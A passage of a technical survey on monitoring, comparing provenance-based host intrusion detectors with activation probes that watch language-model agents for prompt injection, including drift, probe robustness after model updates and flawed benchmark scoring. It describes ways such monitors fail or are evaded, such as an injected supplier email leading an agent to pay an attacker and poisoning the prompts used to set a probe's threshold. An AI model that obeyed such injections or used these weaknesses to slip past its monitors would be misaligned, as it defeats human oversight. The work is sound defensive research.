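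Grouping also depends on accurate links. Chittal (2026) found that graphs built from the logs of commercial endpoint products contain even more false links than ordinary provenance graphs do. False links could join unrelated alerts into one group, which might then look like a multi-stage attack.

Ranking alerts by attack stage would suit an attack in which an agent searches for passwords, saves them to a file and uploads the file. It would be much less useful for the injected invoice email, where the whole attack may be a single payment. Someone would also have to establish the usual stages of attacks on agents before a tool could rank alerts this way.

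### Counting what analysts investigate

Benchmarks often count flagged nodes, but an analyst investigates programs, files and addresses. In the cryptocurrency-mining attack described earlier, each run of a program was a separate node. Xiao and colleagues counted both the nodes that five detectors flagged and the distinct entities behind them:

| Detector | Malicious nodes flagged | Malicious entities | Harmless nodes flagged | Harmless entities |
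|---|---|---|---|---|
| NodLink | 27,329 | 112 | 39,817 | 321 |
| Magic | 14,808 | 125 | 112,846 | 9,854 |
| Kairos | 2,069 | 156 | 25,577 | 11,100 |
| Flash | 113 | 113 | 8,368 | 8,368 |
| Orthrus | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

NodLink raised more false alarms than Kairos when they were counted by node, but only about a thirty-fifth as many when they were counted by entity. It also found more than 13 times as many malicious nodes as Kairos but fewer malicious entities. A company that compared the detectors by nodes could therefore misjudge both how well they detect malicious activity and how much work their alerts create.

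The company would still have to group NodLink's output, because even correct alerts can cause fatigue if they keep leading to the same program.

Activation monitors have a similar problem because a probe can score every token. If an agent rereads an email at each step of a task, one injected sentence of 30 tokens could produce hundreds of high scores. An operator should combine these into one alert for that sentence and count alerts rather than tokens when estimating the investigation workload.

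### Language models as investigators

Language models can now do some of this work. Xiao and colleagues gave one an encoded command from the mining attack. The model decoded the command, explained each step, and identified a known mining script and the address of the attacker's server.

A model that lacks information about what is normal on a particular network can also report attacks that didn't happen. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined published reports by OCR-APT, an earlier system in which a language model writes accounts of attacks. The reports described standard monitoring tools as reconnaissance, and a routine backup of the list of installed software as an attempt to gain privileges and remain on the machine.

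Their own system, ANCHOR, gives the model more context. A detector similar to Kairos first selects suspicious periods and links those that share a rare kind of activity. For each process in these periods, the model receives:

- the process's recent interactions with files, other processes and network addresses;
- records of how similar processes normally behave on that network;
- rules about high-risk file access;
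- findings that ANCHOR has already confirmed in the same case.

The model then labels the activity as likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious. If the label is "suspicious", ANCHOR looks up every object involved. If any object has no record of normal use, ANCHOR automatically raises the label to "highly suspicious". Otherwise, the model judges the activity again with the extra records. Only highly suspicious findings go into the case file, so a weak guess cannot influence later judgements.

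On one DARPA data set, ANCHOR's reports included 14 of 16 known signs of the attack, compared with 7 for OCR-APT using the same language model. Without the records of normal behaviour and the case file, ANCHOR found 7 of the 16. On a second DARPA data set, ANCHOR found all 7 signs and OCR-APT found 5. ANCHOR did poorly on two Android data sets, finding 3 of 14 signs and 7 of 18. Investigating a day of audit data with ANCHOR cost $0.67 on the first data set and $1.31 on the second, while OCR-APT cost less than a cent.

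The reports are less reliable as explanations. ANCHOR assigned only 6 of the 16 signs to the correct stage of the attack. Both measures count only true signs, so they don't show how many harmless events the reports describe as attacks. The automatic rule for unknown objects could produce many such errors on a network where people often install new software.

Zheng and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the language model. This is a strong assumption when the model reads file names and commands that an attacker chose. It is even stronger when the model reviews injected emails, because those emails are written to give a language model instructions.

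### A probe first, then a second check

Monitors of language models usually divide the work between two stages. A probe screens everything, and a slower second check, often another language model, reviews what the probe flags. If the probe costs c₁ per item, the second check costs c₂, and the probe flags a share *f* of all items, the average cost per item is

c₁ + f · c₂

Probes such as Google DeepMind's for Gemini use much less compute than a language model, so the total compute depends almost entirely on *f*.

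*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs across many of its products. It also cites *Constitutional Classifiers++* and Google DeepMind's work on Gemini as evidence that putting probes in front of larger classifiers cuts costs more than tenfold. By the formula, a saving that large requires the probe to flag fewer than one item in ten.

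In this design, a false alarm from the probe triggers one extra check and does not interrupt the user, so the first threshold can be looser than if the probe blocked actions itself. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second check. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the second check catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Its false positive rate could be very low, since both stages have to flag the same harmless text, but they may both do so when the text closely resembles an attack.

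Kale and Vishwanath measured the number of second checks for six open models on AgentDojo, assuming that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. They compared a standard probe with one whose training data also included harmless counterparts of the attacks, such as the same moment in a task without the injection. These are medians over the six models:

| Measure | Standard probe | Probe trained with harmless counterparts |
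|---|---|---|
| Second checks per million outputs, default threshold | 315,000 | 74,000 |
| Time for these checks at one second each | 88 hours | 21 hours |
| Successful attacks flagged, familiar applications | 79% | 95% |
| Successful attacks flagged, new applications | 80% | 82% |
| Successful attacks flagged, new applications, threshold reset on their traffic | 87% | 74% |

The first two rows are for familiar applications. In the third and fourth rows, the threshold flags 1% of normal outputs in the applications used for training. A successful attack is one that the agent carried out.

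The default threshold is a score of 0.5, regardless of how many checks an operator can run. A stricter threshold sends far fewer outputs to the second check. If it flags 1% of harmless outputs and 95% of attacks, the second check receives about 19,400 outputs per million, which would take 5.4 hours to process. The last row of the table also shows that the extra training data did not help in every case, so operators should compare probes on their own application.

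People could not do these 74,000 second checks, which would take almost 25,000 hours at the 20 minutes per alert that Hassan and colleagues assumed for NoDoze. A model therefore has to do them, with people reviewing only the cases it confirms or cannot decide.

Kale and Vishwanath assume the second check catches every attack it receives, so their detection rates are upper limits for the whole system. Their 1% attack rate is also higher than estimates for web pages. With fewer attacks, nearly all second checks would be on harmless outputs.

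### What should accompany an activation alert

An analyst can follow the path in a NoDoze alert to a downloaded file, but an activation alert might consist only of a score, such as 0.93 at layer 20.

The score also answers a narrower question than the reviewer's. Kale and Vishwanath's probes detect that an agent has read an injection, whether or not it obeys. For the invoice agent, a useful alert would need to include evidence about what happened next, as in this invented example:

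| Information | Example | What it helps the reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged passage and its source | The last sentence of a supplier's email, which the agent opened in its third tool call | Whether the text contains an instruction |
| The user's request | List the invoices due this week | Whether the user asked for that action |
| Later tool calls | A payment to the account named in the email | Whether the agent acted on it |
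| Earlier scores for similar text | No other email from this supplier has passed the threshold | Whether the score is unusual here |
| Reruns without the passage | No payment in 20 runs, compared with 5 in 20 with the passage | Whether the passage caused the payment |

The client's log can supply the first three items if the monitor records which tokens the probe flagged. The fourth serves the same purpose as ANCHOR's records of normal behaviour. A fixed format may itself improve decisions. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment in which analysts who followed a set investigation process were 2.5 times as likely to assess an alert accurately.

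The reruns provide evidence that host analysts rarely have. It is hard to repeat an intrusion on a company's computers with one file removed, but a developer can delete a sentence and run the agent again with simulated tools. One rerun is not enough, because agents do not always obey an injection. With one common attack format, Kale and Vishwanath's agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs. If an agent obeys 20% of the time, then with the injected sentence still present it has an 80% chance of making no payment in one run and an 11% chance of making none in ten.

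These tests are only possible if the evidence still exists. Hassan and colleagues found that endpoint products often delete logs after a few days, sometimes before an analyst has opened the alert. Their system, RapSheet, therefore keeps a smaller graph that preserves the connections between alerts with 63% fewer links on average. An agent's operator needs to keep the full text, the tool results and the exact versions of the model and the probe so that a reviewer can recompute the activations.

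An alert is harder to investigate when the text contains no suspicious passage, such as when a deception probe fires on an ordinary-looking answer. As with a GAVEL alert on innocent text, reading the answer will not settle whether the probe is wrong. A reviewer could check whether a separately trained probe also fires, or rerun the task with small changes to see whether the agent misbehaves. If neither test finds anything, the alert may justify monitoring that agent more closely, but it is weak evidence that the agent did something wrong.

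## Changes in normal behaviour and in the monitored model

A monitor's threshold and its model of normal activity come from data collected at one time and place, and three kinds of change can make them wrong. In the invoice example, suppliers might start writing in another language, which would change the agent's normal activity. The company might put the same monitor on a second agent that answers customers' questions. Or the provider might update the model whose activations the monitor reads. Host detectors face the same three kinds of change when people take up new work, security teams copy a trained detector to other computers, and programs receive updates.

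Security researchers often call all of these changes concept drift. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) separates them into changes in how common certain inputs are, in the base rate of attacks, and in what the same input means. The paper adds that in practice it is very hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each.

### Moving a detector to another machine

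A company with thousands of computers would like to train one detector and copy it to all of them. Xiao and colleagues tested this approach with five detectors, using data from two services at a large technology company. One protects about 5,000 Windows users, and the other protects about 10,000 users of Linux cloud servers.

For these tests, they staged an attack in which malware installed a backdoor on a Windows test machine. They trained each detector on harmless activity from the same machine, then from a real user's Windows computer, then from a Linux test machine. The table gives the AUROC on the staged attack.

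| Detector | Trained on the same machine | Trained on another Windows computer | Trained on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| NodLink | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The average fell by 27 percentage points on another computer and by 38 on another platform. Thresholds also worked less well. Flash flagged 4.8% of harmless nodes when trained on the same machine and 83% when trained on the other Windows computer.

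Unfamiliar activity is only part of the explanation. The real user's computer had made network connections and downloaded files, as the attacker did, so the attack differed less from the normal activity of a detector trained on that computer. A monitor trained on a busy general-purpose agent could have the same weakness.

In the opposite direction, with detectors trained on Windows data and tested on Linux, the average AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.64. The Linux training data consisted mostly of processes starting and stopping, while the Windows data were more varied, and some detectors apparently learned more from them. A machine's own history is therefore not always the best training data for it. But each platform had only one staged attack, so another attack could easily change the ranking of the detectors.

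### A computer whose activity keeps changing

Xiao and colleagues also studied a Windows computer on which new file names, command-line options and network addresses appeared every day. They trained the detectors on one day of activity and tested them on the following week. Magic, Flash and NodLink all had false positive rates above 23%. Kairos stayed below 12% and Orthrus below 1%, but Orthrus flags very little. It found one of 44 malicious nodes in the staged Windows attack.

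One day is a short training period, but researchers' usual test data make the problem look much smaller than it is. In one of the DARPA collections, fewer than a fifth of the records were unfamiliar for over 96% of processes. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and for about 20% every record was unfamiliar. *ORCHID* (2024) notes that public data sets cover only several days, which makes drift hard to study. It shortened the training period to imitate drift and found that harmless activity looked increasingly abnormal over time.

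The false alarms had three causes. About half of those from Magic and Flash came from activity that was present in the training data but rare. For example, the Windows program `svchost.exe` ran more than 2,000 different scripts to collect hardware information, and the detectors flagged all of them. Other false alarms came from entirely new activity, such as the user downloading many images during an online meeting. The third cause, which accounted for most of NodLink's false alarms, was familiar activity with a new file name, command-line option or address.

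More training data should help with rare activity, but it can't cover activity that hasn't happened yet. A detector could avoid the third problem by ignoring names, as Magic does. However, Xiao and colleagues found that detectors using names and command lines often detect attacks better, so a detector that ignores names would probably miss more attacks.

### Grouping similar alarms

Since they could not prevent these false alarms, they tried to recognise them afterwards. Their method describes each flagged process by the files, processes and addresses it interacts with. The weight of each object is

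weight = number of interactions × log(N / n)

where N is the number of processes and n is the number that interact with that object. A system file that every process uses gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero, so the description depends on more distinctive objects. A standard clustering algorithm then groups processes with similar descriptions, and the method dismisses every group of more than 20 as false alarms.

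This reduced NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. Instead of dismissing groups, analysts can also investigate one process from each. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so this would save about two thirds of the work.

Dismissing large groups is the riskier option because it is safe only if attacks do not repeat themselves. In the cryptocurrency-mining attack described earlier, most of NodLink's correct alerts were for repeated runs of the same programs, which could easily form a group larger than 20. The published results show how many false alarms the method removes but not how many real attacks it would dismiss. Investigating one process per group at least gives an analyst a chance to notice a repeated attack.

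### Retraining on recent data

One remedy for drift is to keep training the detector. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a provenance-based detector that updates its model after every time window. This design has to deal with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. Otherwise, a program that runs once a month could cause a false alarm every month.

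The usual solution is rehearsal, which means training the network on old examples again while it learns new ones. But the examples have to be harmless, and a detector that could reliably pick out the harmless ones would not need any further training. As a compromise, METANOIA tracks which processes have a suspicious state and rehearses only unusual processes that do not. Ying and colleagues report that precision improved by 29% to 54% over earlier detectors, depending on whether they counted windows, graphs or nodes. An attacker who avoids everything METANOIA defines as suspicious can still influence the model.

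An attacker could exploit continual updating by increasing activity gradually. Suppose a computer normally sends 100 MB a day, and a detector raises an alarm if a day's total is more than 20% above the average. Every night, the detector computes a new average from 90% of the old one and 10% of that day's total. An intruder who keeps the total 19% above the current average never triggers an alarm, and raises the average by 1.9% a day. After 100 days the average is about 657 MB, and the computer can send 782 MB a day without an alarm.

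A detector with a fixed average of 100 MB would have raised an alarm on the second day, when the total reached 121 MB. It would also raise one every day if the company's business grew by a quarter. Analysts can't distinguish the two cases using the figures alone, because the updated detector is working as designed in both. Waiting a few weeks before training on new data gives analysts time to discover an intrusion first, but some intruders stay hidden longer.

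### Unicorn: modelling change without learning from it

Han, Pasquier and colleagues (2020), in *UNICORN*, wanted a detector that expects a system to change but that an intruder cannot retrain. Their detector, Unicorn, learns during training how a system moves from one stage to another, and after that its model stays fixed. It works as follows:

1. Count small patterns in the provenance graph. Each pattern consists of a node and what led to it, up to three steps back in most of the tests.
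2. Gradually reduce the weight of old patterns, using e^(−λΔt), where Δt is a pattern's age and λ controls the speed of forgetting. Patterns with a causal link to current activity keep their full weight, so an intruder can't simply wait for the detector to forget the break-in.
3. At regular intervals, compress the counts into a list of 2,000 numbers.
4. During training, group similar lists into stages, such as start-up and steady operation, and record the order in which they occur.
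5. In use, raise an alarm if the latest list fits neither the current stage nor one that may follow it.

The same activity can therefore be normal during start-up and abnormal a week later.

Han and colleagues tested Unicorn on a server that automatically builds software, using two kinds of attack designed to resemble the server's normal work. Unicorn detected 96% of the first kind with a precision of 85%, and 80% of the second kind with a precision of 75%. Each test had as many attacks as harmless runs, so these figures imply that Unicorn flagged roughly one in six harmless runs in the first test and one in four in the second. Detection was best with slow forgetting (λ = 0.02), and worse with no forgetting or immediate forgetting.

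Unicorn still raises a false alarm for any normal behaviour that did not occur in training. Han and colleagues acknowledge that administrators may need to retrain it periodically on data known to be free of attacks. They designed Unicorn for servers with well-defined tasks and expect more difficulty with workstations. By the same reasoning, a model of stages might suit the invoice agent, which always searches, reads and then pays, but not an agent that does something different for every user.

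### Transcend: rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to leave a classifier unchanged but stop trusting it on inputs unlike its training data. Transcend does this for malware classifiers. Classifying malware differs from monitoring a running computer, but the method works with many kinds of classifier. Barbero and colleagues explained why it works and made it fast enough for practical use.

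The method first needs a score for how unusual an example is, such as its distance from the average of its class. After the classifier has chosen a class for a new example, the method compares the example with past members of that class:

p = number of past members at least as unusual / number of past members

Suppose a classifier labels an app harmless, and only 6 of 200 past harmless apps were at least as unusual as this one, so *p* is 0.03. If the threshold for that class is 0.05, the method rejects the classification and sends the app to an analyst. The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for *p*, because a classifier can assign high confidence to an input far from anything in its training data.

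They evaluated this on about 259,000 Android apps, training the classifier on apps from 2014 and testing it on apps from the next four years. They measured F1, which combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. In two of the three versions of the method, F1 on the accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years, and the classifier would have been wrong about every app that the method rejected. One of these versions had an F1 of 0.83 over all four years, compared with 0.48 without rejection and 0.53 with rejection based on the classifier's own probabilities.

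Analysts had to examine about 26 rejected apps a day, and an earlier study estimated that an average company could handle 80. The rejection rate rose each year as malware changed. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating such a rise as a signal to retrain, so rejection mainly gives engineers more time to retrain.

They also tested DroidEvolver, a malware detector that updates itself by treating its own predictions as correct labels. Its performance was mediocre but steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months. Wrong labels had made the model worse, which led it to produce more of them. No attacker had targeted the updates, so continual learning can go wrong even without an attack.

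An activation monitor could use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual each case is and send rejected cases to a second check. That check could have a heavy workload, since adding this distance flagged almost every harmless conversation in the Swahili test described earlier. Rejecting unusual cases also does nothing against an attack that looks familiar.

### New inputs to an unchanged model

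Probes can fail on new kinds of text even when the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes perform poorly on multi-turn conversations and long texts. This did not greatly surprise them, since such inputs are also harder for language models. Moving to new applications also affected the injection probes that Kale and Vishwanath tested, and one of Gao's thresholds failed on new tasks from the same benchmark.

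*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes less dependent on where their training data came from. It describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples instead of by its raw numbers. Standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.63 on another set, while probes using these similarities reached 0.75. The two kinds of probe did about equally well (0.78) at distinguishing the kinds of text that safety filters look for, so the benefit depends on what the probe has to detect.

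### What updates do to probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse.

There were twelve updates of two main types, quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. The fine-tuning here used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Developers can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA adds them to a quantized model.

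With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 cases. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

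The cases are far from independent, since many differ only in the layer or in which part of the same data trained the probe. But the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very large and appeared in both models. This may be because developers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs and use fine-tuning to change them.

The frequency of large drops also varied by probe. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal information probe reads. However, fine-tuning on refusals had little effect on the refusal probe, so an operator can't assume that the probe closest to the training topic will degrade most.

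Even a small fall in AUROC can matter. For high-stakes situations, the median fall was only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

Changes in how the same model runs have less effect. Khatri (2026, *Same Probe, Different Numbers*) trained 768 probes and varied the numerical precision and the number of inputs processed at once. The probes' rankings held up well, but individual verdicts changed two to nine times as often as the change in accuracy suggested, because verdicts that became correct offset those that became wrong. An analyst who recomputes the activations behind an alert may therefore get a score on the other side of the threshold if the original score was close to it.

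### Moved signals and erased signals

An update to a model can make a probe fail by moving the information the probe reads or by removing it. Suppose each activation in a toy model has two numbers, and texts with personal information have the activation (1, 0) while other texts have (−1, 0). A probe that reads the first number separates them perfectly. If fine-tuning moves the activations to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the probe reads zero for both, although the second number now separates them just as well. If fine-tuning instead moves both to (0, 0), no probe could separate them.

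Duan tested which of these had happened by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models. This produces pairs of activations from which one can fit a matrix *A* that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones:

A · h_new(x) ≈ h_old(x)

The original probe then reads the converted activations. In the toy example, *A* would rotate the activations back by a quarter turn. No matrix could restore a difference that the update had erased, because every matrix converts identical activations into identical results.

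Of 216 cases in this test, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. Recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough to count as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but most of the recoveries were nearly complete. For personal information, the AUROC was 0.855 before the update and 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs, the probes got worse. In a separate test, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss. These results suggest that fine-tuning had moved the signals rather than erased them.

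The conclusion applies most clearly to the properties tested. All four probes classified the prompt, and an updated model still has to represent what the prompt contains. Fine-tuning could more deeply change the model's own processing, such as whether it treats an email as an instruction. In a small comparison of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

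### What two small models cannot show

Duan tested one model of 2 billion parameters and one of 7 billion from a different developer, so the results cannot establish whether probes are more or less fragile in larger models. Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage. Its predictions were clearly better than simple averages for new types of update, but not for the other model. All the fine-tuning used small LoRA additions, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of replacing a model with a new release.

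*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied larger changes in four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. Probes trained on the original model to detect harmful requests worked about as well on its successors. On the main test set, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

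This happened even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is 82% even at 35°. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation.

The two studies are compatible because Tsatsos tested only harmful requests and chose the layers that worked best, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers and included a fairly weak probe for personal information. A weak probe can fail after a small adjustment even though a strong one can still work after a major release, so an operator has to test the particular probe and can't rely on the size of the update.

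### Resetting the threshold

A test that uses only AUROC can miss the most serious failures. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through a range of public model updates. When Mistral 7B became a chat model, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. A later update of that chat model cut the detection rate from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. By Duan's criteria, no probe failed in any of the 18 combinations of update and data in the main test.

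Realignment did not reliably bring the false positive rate back to its target. With one way of fitting the matrix, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every group of tests, and with another it was off by that much in one third to two thirds of them. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold, which requires only harmless prompts scored by the new model.

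Attackers can then target those prompts. If the threshold is set so that 1% of 1,000 stored prompts can exceed it, ten prompts can score above it. An attacker who replaces ten stored prompts with harmful ones that score very high uses up that allowance, and the threshold rises above the scores of all the harmless prompts. In the tests, the monitor then detected less than 2% of harmful prompts. Similarly, a host intrusion detector can be compromised by an intruder who is present during its training period.

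### Known and unannounced changes

The monitor's operator normally also runs the model, and so knows about an update before it takes effect and can compare the monitor's scores for both versions on the same texts. Any difference must come from the update or from a change in how the software runs the model. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and making quick checks after quantization. After an update, the operator would rescore stored harmless texts and known attacks, reset the threshold, and realign or retrain the probe if it still misses too many attacks.

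Host software updates are similar. Forrest and colleagues could have sent their 112 test messages to a new version of sendmail and seen which windows had not appeared before. But when a person changes jobs or a company finds new suppliers, nobody tells the detector's operator, and there is no old version to compare with.

An operator can watch for a rise in alarms or rejected inputs, but either could come from new harmless work or a real attack, so someone has to examine a sample. A fall in alarms is more dangerous because it gives analysts nothing to investigate, so the operator also has to review some unflagged cases at random and regularly run test attacks.

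An update can also change how an agent behaves. The new model may call tools in a different order or write longer messages, and the stored texts from the old model will not include this behaviour. The operator therefore needs to collect and review some of the new model's runs before relying on the new threshold.

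## Why benchmark scores did not predict performance in use

Provenance-based detectors had near-perfect published scores, yet few companies used them. Jiang and colleagues called this surprising when they presented Orthrus. Computing costs and the effort of sorting alerts partly explain it, but the scores were also misleading. They came from a small set of recordings, and the scoring rules made detectors look better than they were. Researchers have since found similar faults in tests of probes for prompt injection.

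### The DARPA datasets

Most researchers test these detectors on recordings that DARPA published between 2018 and 2020, made during exercises in which attackers broke into computers while software recorded system events. The three collections, E3, E5 and OpTC, each contain several recordings, with names such as Cadets and Theia. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, list nine recordings that they prepared for reuse. The smallest takes up 4.8 GB when loaded into a database, and the largest takes up 276 GB.

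A large recording can still contain too few attacks to show how well a detector works. The Cadets recording from E3 contains three. If a detector catches each attack independently with probability *p*, it catches all three with probability p³. When *p* is 0.37, p³ is about 5%, so a perfect result on Cadets doesn't rule out that the detector misses more than 60% of attacks.

Researchers also have to decide for themselves which nodes belonged to an attack, since DARPA's written reports describe the attacks only in outline. Bilot and Pasquier describe three common methods that inflate the results:

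- Count every node within two links of a known attack node as malicious.
- Score events in batches, so that harmless events in the same batch as an attack count as correct detections.
- Count everything that descends from the attack's starting point, including the normal work of a program after an attacker has hijacked it.

Earlier studies had labelled thousands of nodes as malicious. Bilot, Pasquier and their co-workers compared DARPA's reports with the data by hand and found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per recording.

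### Eight detectors in one framework

Bilot and colleagues re-implemented eight detectors in a single framework for *Sometimes Simpler is Better* and used 453 days of computing time to test them. They identified nine shortcomings. Several limit practical use, such as coarse alerts, thresholds set by hand and designs too slow for real-time detection. Others undermine the published comparisons. Researchers had tuned their own detectors but not the ones they compared them with, and had not measured how much results varied between training runs. Some detectors had learned their text features partly from the test data.

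The usual metrics also don't account for which attack a node belongs to, so a detector that finds fifty nodes from one attack and none from another scores higher than a detector that finds one node from each. The audit introduced attack detection precision (ADP), which measures how precise the alerts are as lowering the threshold catches more attacks. An attack counts as caught once the detector flags one of its nodes. ADP is 1 if every attack has at least one node that scores above all the harmless nodes, and close to 0 if nearly all the alerts are false at the thresholds needed to catch the attacks.

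Results can vary widely between runs. When Moon and colleagues later trained NodLink five times on Cadets, its ADP ranged from 0.00 to 0.67, so a paper that reported only the best run would be very misleading.

Velox, the simple detector that came out of the audit, matched the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets. The coding error described earlier makes it less clear why Velox did so well, but researchers had clearly not shown that complex detectors needed their complexity. Bilot and Pasquier also asked whether the DARPA data are realistic, citing work showing that much of the harmless activity is synthetic, and so easy to dismiss, and that the attacks are unusually conspicuous.

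### How seven correct alarms became a precision of 0.938

Moon and colleagues inspected the released code of nine detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 93.8% on Cadets. It raised 994 alarms among 357,173 nodes, but only seven of the flagged nodes were on its developers' own list of malicious nodes, so its precision by an ordinary count was 0.7%.

The difference comes from a scoring rule called neighbourhood credit. Under this rule, a detector gets credit for a malicious node if it flagged anything within two links of it. False alarms within two links of a malicious node don't count against the detector. ThreaTrace's alarms earned credit for 12,847 of the 12,852 nodes on the list, and 843 false alarms remained, so the precision was

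12,847 / (12,847 + 843) = 0.938

This figure is very different from the share of alarms worth investigating because its denominator is nearly fourteen times the number of alarms.

Precision also depends on which list of malicious nodes is used. The list from Orthrus's developers has only 46 for the same recording. With this list, ThreaTrace's precision was 3.7% with neighbourhood credit and 0.9% without it. Switching from the long list to the short one reduced Magic's precision from 94.4% to less than 0.1%, although the alarms were identical. Moon and colleagues do not say which list is right, but differences between published precisions mostly reflect the lists and scoring rules used.

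They also found that four of the nine releases used the test labels to choose part of the detector. The code for Orthrus and Velox kept whichever checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) did best on the test attacks. ThreaTrace used the test results to decide which trained models to accept, and Magic used them to set its threshold. A company can't do any of this because it has no labels for future attacks. The released code for Flash and NodLink did not use the test labels in this way.

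To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies each of Orthrus and the corrected Velox on two recordings. They used test labels to choose one of seven checkpoints, then compared it with the final one. The table gives the average ADP.

| Detector and recording | Checkpoint chosen with test labels | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, Cadets | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Velox, Cadets | 0.334 | 0.179 |
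| Orthrus, Theia | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, Theia | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Without the test labels, the scores fell by 44% to 52%. Most of the lost score had come from picking the checkpoint that happened to score highest for each copy. When Moon and colleagues instead chose the stage of training at which the other 39 copies did best on average, ADP was within 0.04 of the final checkpoint's. Orthrus still scored higher on Cadets and Velox on Theia, so two studies can agree on which detector is better even when both report scores that are far too high.

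ADP can also obscure how much work an analyst has to do. One copy of Orthrus had an ADP of 0.501, but an analyst working down its ranked list would have had to review 6,753 nodes before reaching the first one from the last attack.

### A list of familiar program names

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) used a trivial detector as a baseline for three published detectors and for Theseus, a larger neural network they built. The baseline was an allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or path did not occur in training. They used the same labels for every detector and did not use the test period to choose checkpoints or thresholds. They set each learned detector's threshold to its highest score on harmless validation data. The table gives F1 on four E3 recordings.

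| Recording | Allowlist | Orthrus | Velox | Magic | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0 | 0.097 | 0 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the best F1 on all four, but even 0.273 is poor, and an attacker who used only programs already on the machine would evade it completely. The result mainly shows that a learned detector's score on these recordings is weak evidence that it has learned to do more than recognize new names.

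A detector can catch an attack and still have a low F1. Suppose an attack involves 200 processes, and a detector flags one of them and nothing else. Its precision is 100% and its detection rate is 0.5%, so its F1 is about 0.01. Velox had a similar result on Cadets. Its precision averaged 88% across runs and its ADP was 0.87, but it found fewer than 1% of the attack's processes.

Guerra and colleagues distinguish detecting an attack, for which one good alert is enough, from recovering its parts, which an investigator needs to establish what the intruder did. Researchers disagree about how much of the second task a detector should do. Bilot and Pasquier argue that a practical detector should catch every attack with few false alarms but need not find every node. An analyst, or a tool such as Orthrus's tracing step, can then follow the links from the first alert. This is reasonable when the graph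 contains those links, but the usual graphs leave out events that involve something other than a process, file or network connection. Such events make up more than half of those in the raw data for Trace and Theia.

AUROC does not reveal either problem. Magic had an AUROC of 0.997 on Trace but caught nothing at its threshold, much like Gao's averaged AgentDojo monitor.

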